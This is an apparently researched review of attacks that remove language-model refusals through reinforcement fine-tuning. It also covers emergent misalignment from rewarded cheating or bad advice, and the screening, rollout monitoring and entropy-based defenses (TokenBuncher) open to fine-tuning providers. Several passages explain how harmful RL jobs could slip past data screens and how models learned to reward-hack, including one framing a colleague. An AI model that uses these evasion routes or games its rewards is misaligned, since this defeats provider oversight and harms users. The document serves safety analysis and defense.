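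Zhang and colleagues tried to repair models after deliberate attacks that used harmful answers or reversed preference pairs. The repairs were only partly successful overall. Ordinary DPO, with refusals marked as preferred, was generally the most effective repair on Llama-3.1-8B, but it noticeably reduced the model's general ability. Repairing Llama-3.1-8B after reversed DPO sometimes made it less safe. Some repairs also made Gemma 2 less safe, even though the attacks themselves had not worked on it.

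These results suggest that repairing a model can be harder than attacking it, even when the repair data contain refusals. None of these attacks used reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that repair after harmful reinforcement learning is impossible.

### Whether rewards can make a model broadly misaligned

Neither Russinovich and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether their attacked models gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The closest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

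In 2025, Wang and colleagues produced this effect with reinforcement learning by training OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the models became more misaligned on unrelated questions. They also became less coherent, so the researchers evaluated the latest version of each model that still gave mostly coherent answers.

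A grader's score contains much less information than a written answer, so the researchers infer that the models already had some representation of a misaligned character that training could strengthen. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. The original o3-mini often described itself as ChatGPT, while models rewarded for bad answers sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

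The researchers found further support inside versions of GPT-4o that supervised training had made misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates.

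Helpful-only versions of o3-mini became more misaligned than safety-trained ones under reinforcement learning, but safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became under supervised training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers. If so, removing a model's refusals could make it more vulnerable to broad misalignment in later reinforcement learning, even if the model isn't broadly misaligned yet.

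### Rewards for cheating

Later studies rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks instead of giving bad advice, and the results were less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo and gpt-oss models at the UK AI Security Institute. They either described possible cheats in the prompt or first trained the models on synthetic documents about them. Many of the models learned to cheat, but broad misalignment varied between models and tests. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions.

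In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b no such information. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, but the researchers found essentially no broad misalignment in either. Both were capable of it, since they had become broadly misaligned under supervised training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks without changing character, but they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a different result.

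Rewarding bad behavior can therefore cause broad misalignment but doesn't always do so. The type of behavior may matter, since cheating on a programming test doesn't require any intent to harm, whereas bad medical advice directly endangers the user. The experiments also differ in their models and training methods, so this comparison is only suggestive. GRP-Obliteration and HarmRLVR reward another behavior, complying with harmful requests. The helpful-only GPT-4o gives some reason to expect that such training mostly removes refusals, but confirming this would require testing the attacked models.

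### Broad effects of reversed preferences

Puri and Prakash tested whether reversed preference pairs have broad effects by training reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful answer marked as preferred. Before this training, a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B never preferred the harmful answer on their advice test. Afterwards, it did so for 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs in the seven areas of advice left out of its training. Its score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points, so a routine check might miss the change.

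Language models trained on the same pairs changed less. After reversed DPO, Llama-3.1-8B gave the harmful answer a higher average probability per token than the other answer in 67% to 71% of pairs, up from 25%. Yet none of its 800 answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. This fits the earlier worked example, in which reversed DPO did not make the harmful answer likely. Supervised training on the harmful answers alone did produce misaligned answers, 1.2% to 8% of the time.

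The reward model is a concern because developers could use it to train other models. Puri and Prakash did not test whether its preference for harmful advice would carry over to a language model trained with it.

### Preventing and reversing broad misalignment

Broad misalignment caused by supervised training can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered the score to 0.5% but was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code. The researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

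Stopping training early can sometimes prevent broad misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models under supervised training mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. With GPT-4o, a lower learning rate eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment while preserving 97.7% of performance on the task. Stopping early protects developers who would otherwise cause misalignment by accident, but an attacker could do the same to get a narrowly harmful model without the wider changes that might reveal it.

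Earlier training may also make a model more resistant. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and caution, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of alignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. Its medical answers still got much worse, so the earlier training mainly limited how far the bad behavior spread. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from rewarding those traits.

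## What reinforcement fine-tuning services expose

Most published attacks used downloaded weights, so no provider could intervene. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can reject a file, stop a job or withhold the finished model. The protection this gives depends partly on what the provider can inspect, which differs between supervised, preference and reinforcement jobs.

### What the provider can inspect

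In a supervised fine-tuning job, the customer uploads all the answers the model will learn from. The provider can check each one before training starts, and a harmful answer in the file is a clear warning sign.

A preference file also contains the answers being compared, but a filter can't detect reversed preferences from their text alone. Suppose a safety dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. A filter that looks only for harmful text will find 1,000 harmful answers whether or not someone has swapped the labels, so it must either block developers who are training refusals or let the attack through. A filter that counts only the harmful answers marked as preferred will find none in the original file and 1,000 in the reversed one.

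A training file for reinforcement fine-tuning may contain no answers. Microsoft (2026) compares the supervised and reinforcement formats using a question about the capital of France. The supervised entry ends with the answer "Paris", while the conversation in the reinforcement entry ends with the question, and "Paris" moves to a separate field for the grader. That field is unnecessary if the grader judges answers without comparing them to a reference.

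| | Supervised job | Preference job | Reinforcement job, provider runs the grader | Reinforcement job, customer computes the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | In the upload | In the upload | In the upload | Arrive during training |
| Answers | In the upload | In the upload | Model writes them during training | Model writes them during training |
| What shows which answers training favors | The answers themselves | The preference labels | The grader and its scores | The numbers the customer sends with each answer |
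| Finished model | Provider can test it | Provider can test it | Provider can test it | Provider can test it, but must do so before any download |

### The argument that reinforcement learning defeats data screening

Feng and colleagues describe the lack of written answers as a major practical advantage of harmful reinforcement learning. They also accept that data filtering gives fine-tuning services some protection. The argument that reinforcement learning defeats this protection has four premises and a conclusion:

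1. A data screen decides whether to accept a job by checking the text that the customer uploads.
2. A harmful supervised job has to include harmful answers in its upload, but a harmful reinforcement job does not.
3. In a reinforcement job, the harmful answers first appear during training, after the screen has approved the file.
4. The grader determines which answers training favors, and the screen does not check the grader.
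5. A reinforcement job can therefore pass the screen and still produce a harmful model.

The argument overstates how well screening works for supervised jobs. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions can also weaken refusals, though less than training on harmful examples does. Reinforcement learning widens this existing gap in data screening.

A reinforcement upload without harmful answers may still contain harmful prompts. A screen can flag these prompts but can't determine the customer's intent from them. As the earlier example of reversed scores showed, a developer training a model to refuse could use the same prompts as an attacker training it to comply. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists content moderation among the service's uses, and a moderation dataset may well be full of harmful text.

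A provider that rejected every job with harmful prompts could turn away many honest customers. Suppose it receives 10,000 jobs, of which 100 have harmful prompts for a legitimate reason and 5 are attacks. A filter that detected harmful prompts perfectly would flag 105 jobs, and fewer than 5% of those would be attacks. But the filter would still reduce the number of graders the provider has to review from 10,000 to 105.

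The argument's weakest premise is that nobody checks the grader. A particular provider may not check it, but nothing in reinforcement learning prevents a provider from doing so. The argument therefore holds for screening that looks only at the uploaded text, but it doesn't show that a provider with access to the grader, the rollouts and the finished model would miss the attack.

### Checking the grader

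When a provider runs the grader, the customer has to submit it with the job. A model-based grader comes with written instructions, so a reviewer can see whether they reward refusing harmful requests or complying with them. A code-based grader is harder to interpret, but the provider can limit what the code does. Microsoft, for example, limits a customer's Python code to 256 kilobytes and two minutes of running time, with no network access, according to its reinforcement fine-tuning guide. These limits make it difficult for the code to include or contact a capable judge of harmfulness.

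Reviewing graders works best when the harmful goal is explicit. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the user-satisfaction reward that led some of Eshuijs and colleagues' models to give harmful advice. An honest customer could also choose such a reward without foreseeing the harm, and the provider would have to find the problem by checking the model's answers.

### Monitoring the rollouts

The model usually generates its rollouts on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect them before training on them. OpenAI's service already collected much of what a monitor would need. At each validation step, it automatically compiled the prompts, model answers and grader outputs into a record the customer could examine.

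A provider could use such data to check whether training favors harmful answers. Suppose a separate classifier sets $h_i$ to 1 if rollout $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. Over $n$ rollouts, the provider calculates

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_iA_i$$

In the earlier GRPO example with one compliant answer in four, $M$ is 1.73 / 4, or 0.43, with the attacker's scores and −0.43 with the developer's. The two jobs have identical prompts and rollouts, but the sign of $M$ distinguishes them. If the scores are unrelated to harmfulness, $M$ should average near zero.

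This calculation is only as reliable as the classifier. It would also give false alarms, for instance when a customer trains a model to write crime fiction and the classifier flags the better stories. A persistently positive value would justify reviewing the job but would not prove an attack.

Monitoring takes relatively little compute. By the earlier rule of thumb, a rollout takes about five units of arithmetic per token. A classifier as large as the model would add one unit, or 20%. A smaller classifier would add less, and checking one rollout in ten with the large one would add only 2%. Reasoning models write long rollouts, but the final answers can be short. In one step of a real job that OpenAI uses as an example, rollouts averaged 3,376 tokens, of which about 46 were outside the reasoning.

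Early in an attack, a monitor would have little to find, because a safety-trained model still refuses nearly everything. At Llama-3-8B's original rate of 1.8%, only about 5 of the 256 rollouts in the first pass of Liu and colleagues' attack would have been fully harmful. More harmful rollouts would appear as the attack began to work, and the provider could stop the job before it finished.

### Testing the finished model

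The provider can test the finished model by giving it harmful requests and checking the answers. The same test applies whether the harmful behavior came from demonstrations, preference pairs or rewards. This is the best reply to the screening argument, because the provider doesn't have to recognize harmful intent in an upload.

The published attacks would be easy to detect this way. In a test with 20 harmful requests, any of the five models that Liu and colleagues attacked would fail about 19. But the researchers worked with downloaded weights and had no reason to hide what they had done, so their results don't show how well a test would detect smaller or more specialized changes.

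A test can reveal only the kinds of behavior that its prompts bring out, so a test of plainly harmful requests could miss broad misalignment of the kind that Wang and colleagues produced in o3-mini. The test also protects the public only if the provider can withhold a model that fails.

### OpenAI's documented checks

OpenAI ran checks before and after training. According to OpenAI's guide, an automated system screens the training file when the customer starts the first job that uses it. The customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting. OpenAI also screens the test file, which the service uses to measure progress. A training file can hold up to 50,000 examples and a test file up to 1,000.

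Customers can choose only from OpenAI's types of grader. These compare text with a reference, get a score from another model, run the customer's Python code on an isolated machine, or combine several scores in a formula. OpenAI runs all of them, so it can inspect the graders and the scores. The guide does not describe a safety review of graders or monitoring of rollouts for harmful content.

After training, OpenAI tests the model's behavior in 13 categories:

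| Area | Categories in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|
| Illegal acts and policy-breaking advice | Illicit instructions; advice that violates policy |
| Hate and harassment | Hate; threatening hate; threatening harassment |
| Self-harm | Instructions or encouragement; stated intent |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors |
| Violence and extremism | Violence; propaganda |
| Private information | Sensitive data; highly sensitive data |

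Each category has its own threshold for failed answers. If a model exceeds any of them, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories caused the problem. A customer can pause a job to try out a partly trained model, but OpenAI screens that version before releasing it. Customers don't pay for the time these safety evaluations take.

This final test addresses much of the screening argument, because it can catch a harmful model whose training file looked acceptable. Outsiders can't easily judge its accuracy, since the guide doesn't give the thresholds, the number of test prompts or the scoring method. The categories mostly describe forbidden content. None specifically covers insecure code or malicious answers to innocent questions, although some such answers could count as illicit instructions or bad advice. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations,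 because its test might not cover the risks of a particular use.

### When customers compute the scores

Some services leave the scoring to the customer. With Tinker, the fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines, customers write the training loop and the loss function and run them on their own computers. Tinker does the heavy computation on the model. Its interface has separate commands for generating text, calculating an update and applying it.

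Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* specifies that for each reinforcement learning example, a customer sends the tokens, the probability the model gave each token when generating it, and an advantage for each token. The customer calculates the advantages beforehand and never has to send the grader, so Thinking Machines can't review the grader's instructions as it could if it ran the grader itself.

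Tinker still receives the text and the advantages. If a customer's code gives harmful answers positive advantages and refusals negative ones, the pattern is visible in the data Tinker needs for training, and a provider could calculate $M$ from it without seeing the grader. In one respect, this is closer to a supervised job than the screening argument assumes, because the harmful answer and its weight both arrive before the model learns from them. But they arrive in small batches throughout training, so checking a file once at the start is not enough.

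Tinker also accepts custom loss functions, which can use the model's token probabilities in any way the customer chooses. The provider may then have no advantage values to inspect, but it could still read the training text and test how the model's behavior changes.

Other companies have similar interfaces. Baseten's *loss functions* documentation describes an interface where customers supply advantages, which can come from their own reward model, and Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes custom losses written in Python. These interfaces are useful for research because a fixed set of graders would rule out many legitimate experiments.

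Microsoft and Amazon offer arrangements between the two extremes. Microsoft has a private preview of graders that run on a remote server and return a score. Microsoft can see the answer and its score, but not necessarily the rule that produced the score. Amazon Bedrock customers can write a reward function that runs on Amazon's machines through its Lambda service. Amazon advises them to minimize calls to outside services, which implies that a reward function can make such calls. Part of the scoring may therefore happen where Amazon can't inspect it.

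When the grader runs on the customer's side, the provider can't see how scores are calculated but can still see which answers score well. The provider's loss of control over the finished model may be more serious. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains how customers can download the LoRA weights that training adds to a model. If the original model is also public, a customer can combine the two and use the result without Tinker. Thinking Machines could test a model before allowing the download, but it cannot monitor the model or shut it off afterwards.

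### What the providers offer in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, on May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one. On July 2, OpenAI extended the restriction to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will not be able to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, on the company's forum, a customer quoted an email from OpenAI that gives the same final date.

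OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end sooner than its other fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026. If the shutdown went ahead, customers who can still run other fine-tuning jobs have no publicly supported OpenAI model to train with a grader. Shutting down a hosted model also ends any misuse of its fine-tuned versions, but a developer can't stop misuse this way once somebody has downloaded the weights.

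Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models through its own cloud and sets its own retirement dates, so OpenAI's closure does not automatically apply to it. Microsoft said that from April 2026 it would be the only company to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o. That month, it made reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini available from 13 regions and added three GPT-4.1 models as graders. Its reinforcement fine-tuning guide lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview.

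Microsoft automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once its cost reaches $5,000. This protects customers from unexpected bills, but it's unlikely to stop an attack, since Huang and colleagues report one that cost $20.

Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock in December 2025, starting with its own Nova 2 Lite model, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) announced. It has since added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Bedrock trains them all with GRPO. Customers training Nova can compute rewards with either a Lambda function or a judge model hosted on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* describes Lambda functions.

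Neither Microsoft's nor Amazon's reinforcement fine-tuning guide describes checks for misuse. Both companies may still have such checks, since companies don't always publish their security measures. Amazon promises that customers' proprietary data will stay within its secure environment during training, but it could keep that promise while screening the data automatically there.

Tinker dropped its waiting list and opened to everyone on December 12, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It offers open-weight models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. In July 2026, Thinking Machines added its own open-weight model, Inkling.

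Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) ban illegal and harmful uses and let the company suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules. They also let it monitor customers' activity and content, by automated or manual review, but state that it has no obligation to. The terms therefore don't show how much monitoring takes place.

Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is a separate policy that covers the company's own models, including when customers use them through Tinker. It forbids customers to remove a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties or operational guidance for violence. This prohibits the attacks described here when the aim is to misuse the model, but a written rule can't by itself prevent them.

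| Provider | Models for reinforcement fine-tuning | Source of the scores | Published safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, scheduled for shutdown in October 2026 | Graders that OpenAI runs | File screening and a 13-category test before deployment |
| Microsoft | o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Graders that Microsoft runs; remote graders in private preview | None described in the reinforcement guide |
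| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Customer's Lambda function, or a hosted judge for Nova | None described in the reinforcement guide |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Inkling | Customer's own code | Usage rules, a right to monitor and a right to suspend |

The provider with the most detailed published checks is leaving the market. Its exit leaves outsiders with less information about how providers screen reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, though it does not prove that the other services are less safe.

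### How much a service adds to the risk

The risk added by a fine-tuning service depends on what an attacker could do without it. Nova 2 Lite and o4-mini are proprietary, so an ordinary customer can change the models' weights only by fine-tuning through a provider. If the provider's checks fail, an attacker could obtain a harmful version of a model that they could not otherwise modify.

A fine-tuning service adds much less to what an attacker can do when the model is small and open-weight. Russinovich and colleagues removed gpt-oss-20b's refusals using downloaded weights, and an attacker who can do the same has little reason to train the model on Bedrock, where Amazon could notice.

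Very large open-weight models fall in between. Anyone can download Inkling, but it has 975 billion parameters. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), running the full-precision version requires at least two terabytes of graphics memory, for example on 16 H200 processors. Liu and colleagues used four H200s to attack an 8-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines advertises that Tinker customers can train a large model by running a Python script on an ordinary computer. The service therefore removes a practical barrier, although an attacker with enough money and skill could rent the hardware elsewhere.

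Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary access to a model and the release of its weights. Fine-tuning lets customers misuse a model more seriously, but the provider can still monitor them, maintain safeguards and revoke access. This ranking makes sense for models that stay on the provider's machines, but is less convincing when customers can download the trained weights and already have access to the original model. The company's terms don't allow customers to download its proprietary models without its written agreement, so the distinction still matters for those models.

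To test what an attacker could gain by removing Inkling's refusals, Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It evaluated them on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that they did not substantially add to what people could already do with existing open-weight models. The result is reassuring about Inkling, but it comes from the company that released the model, and a more capable model could give a different result. In the model card, the company also advises developers to add separate moderation tools rather than rely on refusals alone.

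Most of the published evidence is of little use for judging how well providers' checks work, because the researchers held the models' weights and no provider could screen their files, monitor the rollouts or test the results. Huang and colleagues' attack shows that the risk to hosted services is real, but one successful attack can't show how often others would fail. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes a significant body of research on abusing fine-tuning services and proposes an automated agent to audit jobs. To judge any such check, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful jobs it catches and how many honest customers it blocks, but none of the four providers' guides gives either figure.

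## Defenses that target the reward signal

After a developer releases a model's weights, only defenses built into the weights can still work. Most such defenses aim to resist harmful supervised fine-tuning, but two newer ones, TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization, try to leave an attacker's grader with nothing to reward.

### Why fixed harmful examples are a poor guide

To make a model resist a supervised attack, a developer can simulate one. The developer collects harmful requests with written answers, calculates how training on them would change the weights, and adjusts the model so that this training would either have little effect or ruin the model. Feng and colleagues point out that this simulation is possible because a supervised attack moves the model steadily toward fixed answers.

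Harmful reinforcement learning gives a developer no fixed set of answers to prepare a defense against, because the model writes new rollouts after every update and the grader may reward any of them. A developer who prepares for one set of written answers may therefore prepare for the wrong text.

Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully 1% of the time, in many different wordings, and a defense makes the wordings in the developer's dataset impossible to learn. If those wordings make up a hundredth of the harmful answers, the rate drops from 1% to 0.99%. A supervised attacker who uses the same dataset fails, but the share of groups of eight rollouts that contain a harmful answer stays at about 7.7%.

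A defense should work against attacks that differ from its training examples, and tests with supervised attacks give some idea of how well defenses do this. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that PATCHER lowered attack success by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best defense when the attack used a familiar dataset. The average reduction was 37% on one unfamiliar dataset and 20% on another. The protection also weakened when attack datasets were larger, which the paper attributes to noisier and more varied training paths. Training paths should vary even more in reinforcement learning when the model generates new text on every pass.

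### Older defenses under harmful reinforcement learning

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defenses and finds that each one prepares the model for a limited kind of attacker. It covers the first three defenses in this table, and Liu and colleagues describe the fourth.

| Defense | What it does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Pushes the model's internal activations on harmful answers toward random noise | The attack needs the features that the noise destroyed |
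| CTRAP | Simulates one harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to give a fixed error token in ordinary dialogue | A real attack moves the weights much as the simulated step did |
| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing the activations of safety-relevant layers | The disturbances resemble those of a real attack |
| SafeLoRA | Projects the weight changes from fine-tuning onto a subspace considered safe | Harmful changes lie mostly outside that subspace, and the defender still controls the model |

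Feng and colleagues tested four defenses, RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM. *TamperBench* (2026) describes Booster as reducing what an attacker gains from a single harmful training step. SEAM arranges a model's gradients so that learning harmful answers damages the model's ordinary abilities. The researchers applied each defense to Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, then attacked the models with four reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

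The table averages the published results. The harmful score is the share of answers to two sets of harmful requests that a classifier marked as unsafe. WMDP-evil tests dangerous knowledge, and the ordinary tests are GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-pro.

| Defense | Harmful score after the attack | WMDP-evil after the attack | Ordinary tests before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 54.0% | 64.0% |
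| RepNoise | 61.7% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| CTRAP | 55.4% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| Booster | 52.8% | 29.7% | 45.4% |
| SEAM | 56.6% | 42.8% | 40.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that RepNoise reduced the harmful score by 2.7% and CTRAP by 10.1%. These figures differ slightly from the averages above, but by either measure the two defenses barely helped. Both made the models safer before the attack, when CTRAP's harmful scores were all below 3%, but that protection was gone within 50 training steps.

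The comparison is probably unfair to the older defenses. The researchers ran them with default settings, which lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests by 12 to 24 points, and better tuning might have given more protection with less damage. The published comparison also doesn't include a supervised attack on the same defended models, so it's hard to tell whether the defenses failed because the attack used reinforcement learning or would have failed against any attack in this setup.

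Liu and colleagues tested T-Vaccine against both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning attacks on Llama-3-8B. Before any attack, T-Vaccine lowered the rate of fully harmful answers from 1.79% to 0.50%. When the attacks used 64 harmful prompts, it reduced the success of supervised fine-tuning by 14.7 points and that of reinforcement learning by 6.7 points, but reinforcement learning still succeeded about 90% of the time. When they used 100 harmful and 900 harmless samples, the success of supervised fine-tuning fell by 6.0 points, while that of reinforcement learning rose by 0.8 points. This is the best evidence that a defense can lose much of its effectiveness when the model generates its own training text, though it comes from one model.

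SafeLoRA shows almost no such difference. Liu and colleagues tried two versions, measuring the average harmfulness of answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Attack | No defense | SafeLoRA, weaker version | SafeLoRA, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.81 | 4.49 | 3.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.96 | 4.68 | 3.33 |

They stress that reinforcement learning lost less of its effect, but the gaps are only 0.04 and 0.06 points. SafeLoRA works on the finished weight changes and never uses the training text, so it makes sense that the text's source hardly matters. A rating of 3.33 is still far from safe. The method also helps only providers, because an attacker who holds the weights would not apply it.

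### The entropy bound

TokenBuncher takes advantage of the exploration problem: an attack should stall if the model gives the same refusal every time. Feng and colleagues measure the variety of a model's answers by entropy:

$$H(\pi_\theta)=-\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The sum is over all possible answers $y$ to prompt $x$. If a model has two answers and gives each half the time, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99.9% of the time, the entropy is 0.0079, and if it always gives the same answer, the entropy is zero.

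When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics for 1,000 steps, its accuracy rose while the entropy of its answers fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes progress by using up entropy. A defender might therefore use it up first, on refusals. To support the idea, they proved that

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

where $J$ is the attacker's objective, $\bar H$ is the average entropy over the attacker's prompts, and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the size of the gradient, which tells how strongly the objective pulls on the weights. In the example with two answers, going from an even split to 99.9% divides the entropy by 88 and the bound by about nine.

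The proof has three steps. First, the gradient is an average over the model's answers, and each answer contributes its score, minus the KL penalty, multiplied by a vector. That vector has a 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for every other, minus the model's probabilities for all of them. A model that is nearly certain of its answer has a probability near 1 in the same place, so the vector is usually close to zero. Second, the average squared length of the vector is $1-\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2$, which is never larger than the entropy. Third, a constant $L$ limits how much a change in the weights can alter the model's outputs. Putting these together gives

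$$C=L\,(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible score and $\kappa$ limits how far any answer's log-probability has moved from the reference model's.

The theorem depends on these three limits. Assuming a largest score is reasonable because most graders have one, and Feng and colleagues consider the limit on $L$ realistic for most neural networks. But they assume a fixed $\kappa$ only for early training, while the model is still close to its reference. The theorem therefore describes a slow start and does not rule out success later.

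A small gradient can also produce a sizable update, because GRPO magnifies small score differences and the AdamW optimizer that the researchers used scales each update according to the size of recent gradients. Identical refusals may offer stronger protection, because a consistent grader gives them identical scores, and the model learns nothing from identical scores. Experiments would need to test how close a real model comes to refusing identically every time.

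### Training for low entropy

Feng and colleagues first minimized entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts. After a GRPO attack on Qwen2.5-7B, the defended model's harmful score on HarmBench was only slightly lower than the undefended model's (40.5% versus 45.0%), while on StrongREJECT it was 42.5% versus 78.6%. The model had become predictable on the defender's prompts but less so on the attacker's, where some rollouts still earned high scores that the attack could reinforce.

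They then used reinforcement learning for the defense itself. On harmful prompts, the reward is the negative of the entropy, so the model scores best when it is most certain of each next token. On ordinary prompts, the reward is the negative of the KL divergence from the original model, so the model scores best by staying as it was:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\bar H(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful}\\ -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is ordinary}\end{cases}$$

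Here $\bar H(y\mid x)$ is the average entropy per token of answer $y$. Because the model generates its own answers during this training, they include unusual ones that a fixed dataset would leave out. The researchers used 10,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 800 ordinary ones.

TokenBuncher rewards low entropy, which a model can reach by reliably complying with harmful requests as well as by refusing them. The method therefore relies on the starting model's refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, gave harmful answers to 24.8% of HarmBench requests before any defense. With TokenBuncher, the rate was 12.5% before the attack and 11.5% after it, so the defense held, but the model still gave harmful answers to about one request in eight.

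### Noise that activates during an attack

Low entropy still leaves a weakness in the relative probabilities of the answers that the model almost never gives. Suppose the refusal's first word has a probability of 99.9%. "Sure" may still be thousands of times as likely as a random fragment of text. Once an attack weakens the refusal, "Sure" is the likely replacement, and the model continues with a fluent harmful answer.

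The second part of TokenBuncher, called Token Noiser, scrambles these leftovers. At each position in an answer to a harmful prompt, the training target gives the preferred token $y^\star$ a probability of $1-\lambda$ and spreads the small remainder $\lambda$ randomly over the rest of the vocabulary. The loss at that position is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}}=-(1-\lambda)\log p_\theta(y^\star)-\lambda\sum_{y\neq y^\star}z_y\log p_\theta(y)$$

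where the random weights $z_y$ add up to 1. After a first phase of entropy training alone, the two kinds of training alternate.

If 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 would make a sensible start to a harmful answer, and an attack halves the refusal's probability and the other half goes to random tokens, the chance of a sensible harmful start is about 0.5 × 50 / 100,000, or 0.025%. Nearly everything else in that half is gibberish. Reinforcement learning could still promote the sensible tokens, but only after the model samples them. In normal use the noise should hardly matter, because the model almost never samples such unlikely tokens.

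Without the noise, Qwen2.5-7B with entropy training still had a harmful score of 1.3% on HarmBench after a standard GRPO attack. But it scored 46.7% on WMDP-evil, compared with 8.0% with the noise. Entropy training alone had stopped the model from writing harmful answers, but not from picking the right option in a hostile multiple-choice question.

### Results and cost

With TokenBuncher, the harmful score after the attack averaged 0.6%, compared with 62.9% for undefended models, across the same models, algorithms and requests used to test the older defenses. WMDP-evil scores averaged 7.6%, below the roughly 15% that the original models scored because they refused many questions. Feng and colleagues report an average reduction in harmful score of 52.4%, which is lower than the drop in their detailed results of about 62 percentage points, or 99%.

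The defense had little effect on ordinary use. Average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-pro fell from 64.0% to 63.8%, a relative loss of 0.3%, and creative writing and thinking tasks showed a similar loss. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the defended models complied 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less often, while RepNoise made models refuse about half of the requests. The defended Qwen2.5-3B could also learn new harmless tasks about as well as the original, and it still resisted harmful reinforcement learning afterward.

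These results come from a favorable test, because the defender and the attacker both took their harmful prompts from BeaverTails. TokenBuncher depends on the two sets being similar. In other stress tests, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers varied the attack:

| Stress test | Harmful score on HarmBench | Harmful score on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sampling, larger groups or longer training | At most 1.8% | At most 3.1% |
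| Prompts very unlike the defender's | 13.5% | 14.1% |
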